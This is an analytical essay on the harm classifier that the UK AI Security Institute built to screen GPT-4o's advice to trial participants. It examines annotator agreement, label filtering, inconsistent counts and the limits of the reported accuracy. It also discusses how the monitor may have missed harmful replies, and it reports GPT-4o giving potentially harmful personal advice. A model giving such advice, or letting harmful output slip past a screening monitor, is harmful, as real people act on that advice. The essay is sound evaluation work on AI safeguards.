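The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, built a risk classifier to protect the participants in one of its experiments. In the experiment, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The classifier checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply, the system discarded it and generated another. Harmful advice that the classifier missed could have affected participants, because about three quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice.

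### Harm scales and grades

The institute worked with a contractor, Pareto, and nine expert advisors, including doctors, therapists and life coaches. In focus groups, the advisors wrote separate rubrics for medical, mental-health, relationship and career advice. Each rubric defined harm by how far the advice departed from best practice and by its potential for psychological or physical damage, on a scale from 0 (insignificant) to 4 (severe). GPT-4 then generated examples, each with a user's message and a chatbot's reply, on topics the advisors had chosen.

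Two expert annotators independently graded each of the 6,707 examples. If their grades differed by more than one level, a third expert graded the example without seeing the earlier grades. The last column of the table assumes that annotators used all five levels equally often, which would make chance agreement 20%.

| Domain | Examples | Cohen's kappa | Implied exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
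| Medical | 1,236 | 0.35 | 48% |
| Mental health | 1,553 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Relationships | 1,661 | 0.23 | 38% |
| Careers | 2,257 | 0.25 | 40% |

The team generated examples at every level of harm, so a shortage of harmful examples can't explain these low kappas. Missing context may explain some of the disagreement. Pareto's *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*, the contractor's account of the project, points out that advice to stop taking a medication could save a life or endanger one, depending on the drug, the condition and the patient's history. A short synthetic exchange may not include those details.

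The kappas could also understate how closely the annotators agreed. Suppose one annotator always grades one level higher than the other, except when the other gives the maximum of 4. If the lower grades are spread evenly over the five levels, ordinary kappa is 0, while kappa with quadratic weights is 0.80. Luettgau and colleagues report only Cohen's kappa and don't mention weights, so the figures don't show whether the mental-health annotators disagreed widely or applied slightly different standards.

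### From grades to training labels

The team turned the grades into labels as follows:

1. It ignored the grades of annotators whose overall kappa was below 0.21.
2. If a third expert had graded the example, that grade became the label. Otherwise the label was the rounded average of the two grades, or the one grade left after step 1.
3. It removed 423 examples whose grades had a variance of 1 or more, reasoning that a model would struggle with cases that experts found hard to place.
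4. For the final classifier, it combined levels 0 and 1 into "not harmful" and levels 3 and 4 into "harmful", and left out level 2.

Step 1 can remove good annotators. If a careful therapist shares examples with a colleague who grades at random, their kappa will be about 0, which doesn't show who is at fault. The two annotators who were always one level apart would also fail. The average kappa for mental health, 0.11, is well below the cut-off, so the rule probably excluded many of the mental health annotators. Gold items would have been a fairer test of carelessness.

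Rounding in step 2 matters most near the middle of the scale. An example with grades of 2 and 3 averages 2.5, so it counted as harmful if the team rounded up and dropped out of the binary task if the team rounded down.

The effect of step 3 depends on the variance formula, which the description does not include. For grades of 1, 3 and 2, dividing by the number of grades gives a variance of 0.67, while dividing by one less, as statistical software often does, gives 1.0. With the second formula, the filter would have removed every example that the third expert had graded, making the adjudication pointless. Only 6% of examples were removed, so either large gaps were rare or the team used the first formula.

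Some of the published counts are inconsistent. Removing 423 examples from 6,707 leaves 6,284, not the reported 6,274. The test set of 550 examples is described as 15% of the data, but 15% of 6,274 is 941. Relationship advice made up 37.7% of the training set. If the team had trained on the other 85% of the data, the training set would contain about 2,000 relationship examples, but the whole dataset has only 1,661.

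The most likely explanation is that the team cut the more common harm levels down to the size of the rarest, since it says it balanced the levels exactly. A test set of 550 would then imply about 3,700 examples in total, so the classifier would have learned from far fewer expert labels than the headline figure of 6,707. Mental health examples also fell from 23% of the dataset to 14.7% of the training set, perhaps because so many mental health annotators had failed the kappa rule.

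### How accurate was it?

The team fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B using a classification layer and cross-entropy loss. It matched the final five-level label for about 70% of test examples. With the levels equally common, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, far above the agreement between annotators. This is possible because a model can average out individual errors, and because the team had removed some of the noisiest grades. The examples may also have been unusually easy to learn. GPT-4 wrote them all from a common list of topics, so a random split could put very similar examples in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole topics, such as grief, would have been a stricter test.

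On the binary task, the fine-tuned model was 96% accurate on 440 examples. The same model without fine-tuning scored 77% when prompted to classify the examples, and GPT-4o scored 93%. Fine-tuned models with 3 and 70 billion parameters reached 96% and 97%, so a larger model would have added little.

The gain from 77% to 96% is far too large to be due to chance, but the lead over GPT-4o is less certain. On 440 examples, the fine-tuned model's 96% accuracy means about 18 errors (95% confidence interval 93.7% to 97.5%), and GPT-4o's 93% means about 31 (90.2% to 95.0%). Both models classified the same examples, so the significance of the difference depends on how many errors they shared. If they shared none, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time, and if they shared ten, about 2% of the time. It is safest to conclude that the small fine-tuned model did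 at least as well as the much larger one on this test.

The test was also easier than the classifier's real job, because the team filtered the data before splitting it. Removing the 423 high-variance examples probably had a modest effect. If the classifier got only 60% of them right, its accuracy with them included would be about 94%.

Leaving out level 2 matters more. According to the paper's main text, the system was supposed to flag any reply at level 2 or above, but the binary classifier was not trained or tested on level 2. The 550-example test set seems to have had 110 examples at each level. If the classifier flagged half of the level 2 examples, its accuracy on all 550 would be 87%. If it flagged a fifth, its accuracy would be 81%.

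Disputed cases can lower a classifier's score substantially. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), an offensive-language classifier had an F1 of 0.860 on the texts with the highest annotator agreement and 0.574 on those with the lowest. The institute's filtering therefore probably inflates both GPT-4o's 93% and the 96%, and it could have changed the gap between them in either direction.

### What happened in the trial

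After the trial, the team reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's replies potentially harmful. Without the classifier, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one. The paper's results section makes clear that 0.09% is the share left after manual review, although Pareto and another passage of the paper give it as the share of replies flagged.

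If each of the 22 participants would have received only one such reply, the chatbot wrote roughly 24,000 replies in total. The test accuracy might suggest that the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of safe replies. At that rate, it would have raised about 960 false alarms, and only about 2% of its flags would have been correct. Even that many false alarms would have been acceptable in this trial, because each would only have caused a delay while the chatbot generated another reply.

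Pareto also states that "zero harmful messages were delivered". The trial can't establish this, because the team reviewed only the replies that the classifier had flagged. The classifier would have missed about one harmful reply if it caught 96% of them, and about as many as it stopped if it caught half. The paper claims only that the safeguard kept the harmful replies it had identified from reaching participants, which is correct.

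The classifier may well have caught a smaller share of harmful replies in the trial than on the test. It was trained on short synthetic exchanges, some written to be severely harmful, whereas the trial used GPT-4o to help real people in 20-minute conversations. GPT-4o's mistakes were probably subtler, and some may have depended on something the user had said ten minutes earlier. Level-2 replies could also have passed unnoticed. Luettgau and colleagues add that no participant reported harmful or distressing content, but participants may not recognise bad medical advice.

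The audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues included the missing check. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing which ones the automated systems had flagged. They found six with suicidal or self-harm content, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. When a sample of n cases contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three), so the limit for 600 conversations is 0.5%. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, but the blinding and the published limit make the result more informative than a count of flagged cases alone.

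A similar sample would have given the institute only a loose limit on how many harmful replies the classifier missed. Suppose experts had read 600 of the 24,000 or so replies, chosen at random from those the classifier passed, and found none harmful. Up to 0.5% of the replies, or about 120, could still have been harmful. To show that the classifier missed fewer harmful replies than it caught, the experts would have had to read about 3,300 replies and find none harmful. At $9.17 each, the cost of one clinician's review in Rwanda, those reviews would have cost about $30,000.

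Reading the replies that the classifier came closest to flagging would have been a less laborious way to look for misses. Stamatis and colleagues did something like this with 318 conversations that their LLM judge had flagged in only one or two of four runs, and found no failures among them. Like uncertainty sampling, this kind of check would not reveal mistakes that the classifier made with high confidence.

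The small number of harmful replies also weakens Pareto's conclusion that "You genuinely can't prompt your way to safety". GPT-4o received detailed safety instructions in half of the advice conditions, and its rate of harmful replies did not differ reliably from the rate with minimal instructions. But with only 22 affected participants in total, a simple comparison of two equal groups would have detected a difference only about one time in five, even if the instructions had halved the number affected. Pareto's summary also lists 22 affected people under minimal prompting and about 22 under safety prompting, although 22 is the total for the whole trial.

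### Reasonable choices and a better test

Much of the design suited its purpose. If 0.09% of real replies are harmful, an expert would have to read about 1,100 to find one, so synthetic examples were a sensible way to cover the higher harm levels. Separate rubrics let doctors and career coaches define harm in their own fields. A binary classifier was appropriate because the system had to either show or replace each reply. The 8-billion-parameter model was small enough to check every reply.

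Filtering the training set was also defensible, even though it can remove useful cases near the decision boundary. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven annotators labelled each tissue image. A model trained without the images on which only four or five annotators agreed performed about as well as one trained on all the images. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the classifier that did best on the most disputed texts was trained on clear and mildly disputed ones. Neither experiment concerned harmful advice, but they suggest the institute probably lost little by training on cleaner labels.

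Those results don't justify filtering the test set. The team could have set aside 550 examples, and kept every grade for them, before it excluded any annotator or example. The individual grades would show how often two experts disagreed about whether a reply was above level 1, which is the disagreement that mattered for the trial. A kappa of 0.11 for mental health would matter little if most disagreements were between levels 3 and 4, because both experts would have wanted the reply replaced. But if most were between levels 1 and 2, the experts had no common standard for what to block, and the 96% would depend on a choice between their standards that the figure doesn't show.

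The grades would also show whether the kappa rule had excluded careless annotators or strict ones. Excluding strict annotators would have unintentionally made the classifier more lenient.

Finally, the team could have reported missed harms and false alarms separately for each domain and level. A classifier can be 96% accurate overall and still do much worse on mental health. If the binary test had the same mix of domains as the training set, only about 65 of its 440 examples concerned mental health. The classifier could have misclassified 12 of those (18%) and six other examples and still been 96% accurate overall.

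Pareto reports that the institute has released the model and the dataset. If the release includes each annotator's grades and the examples that the filters removed, other researchers could run most of these checks without hiring new experts. To find out what the classifier missed in the trial, someone would still have to read replies that it passed.
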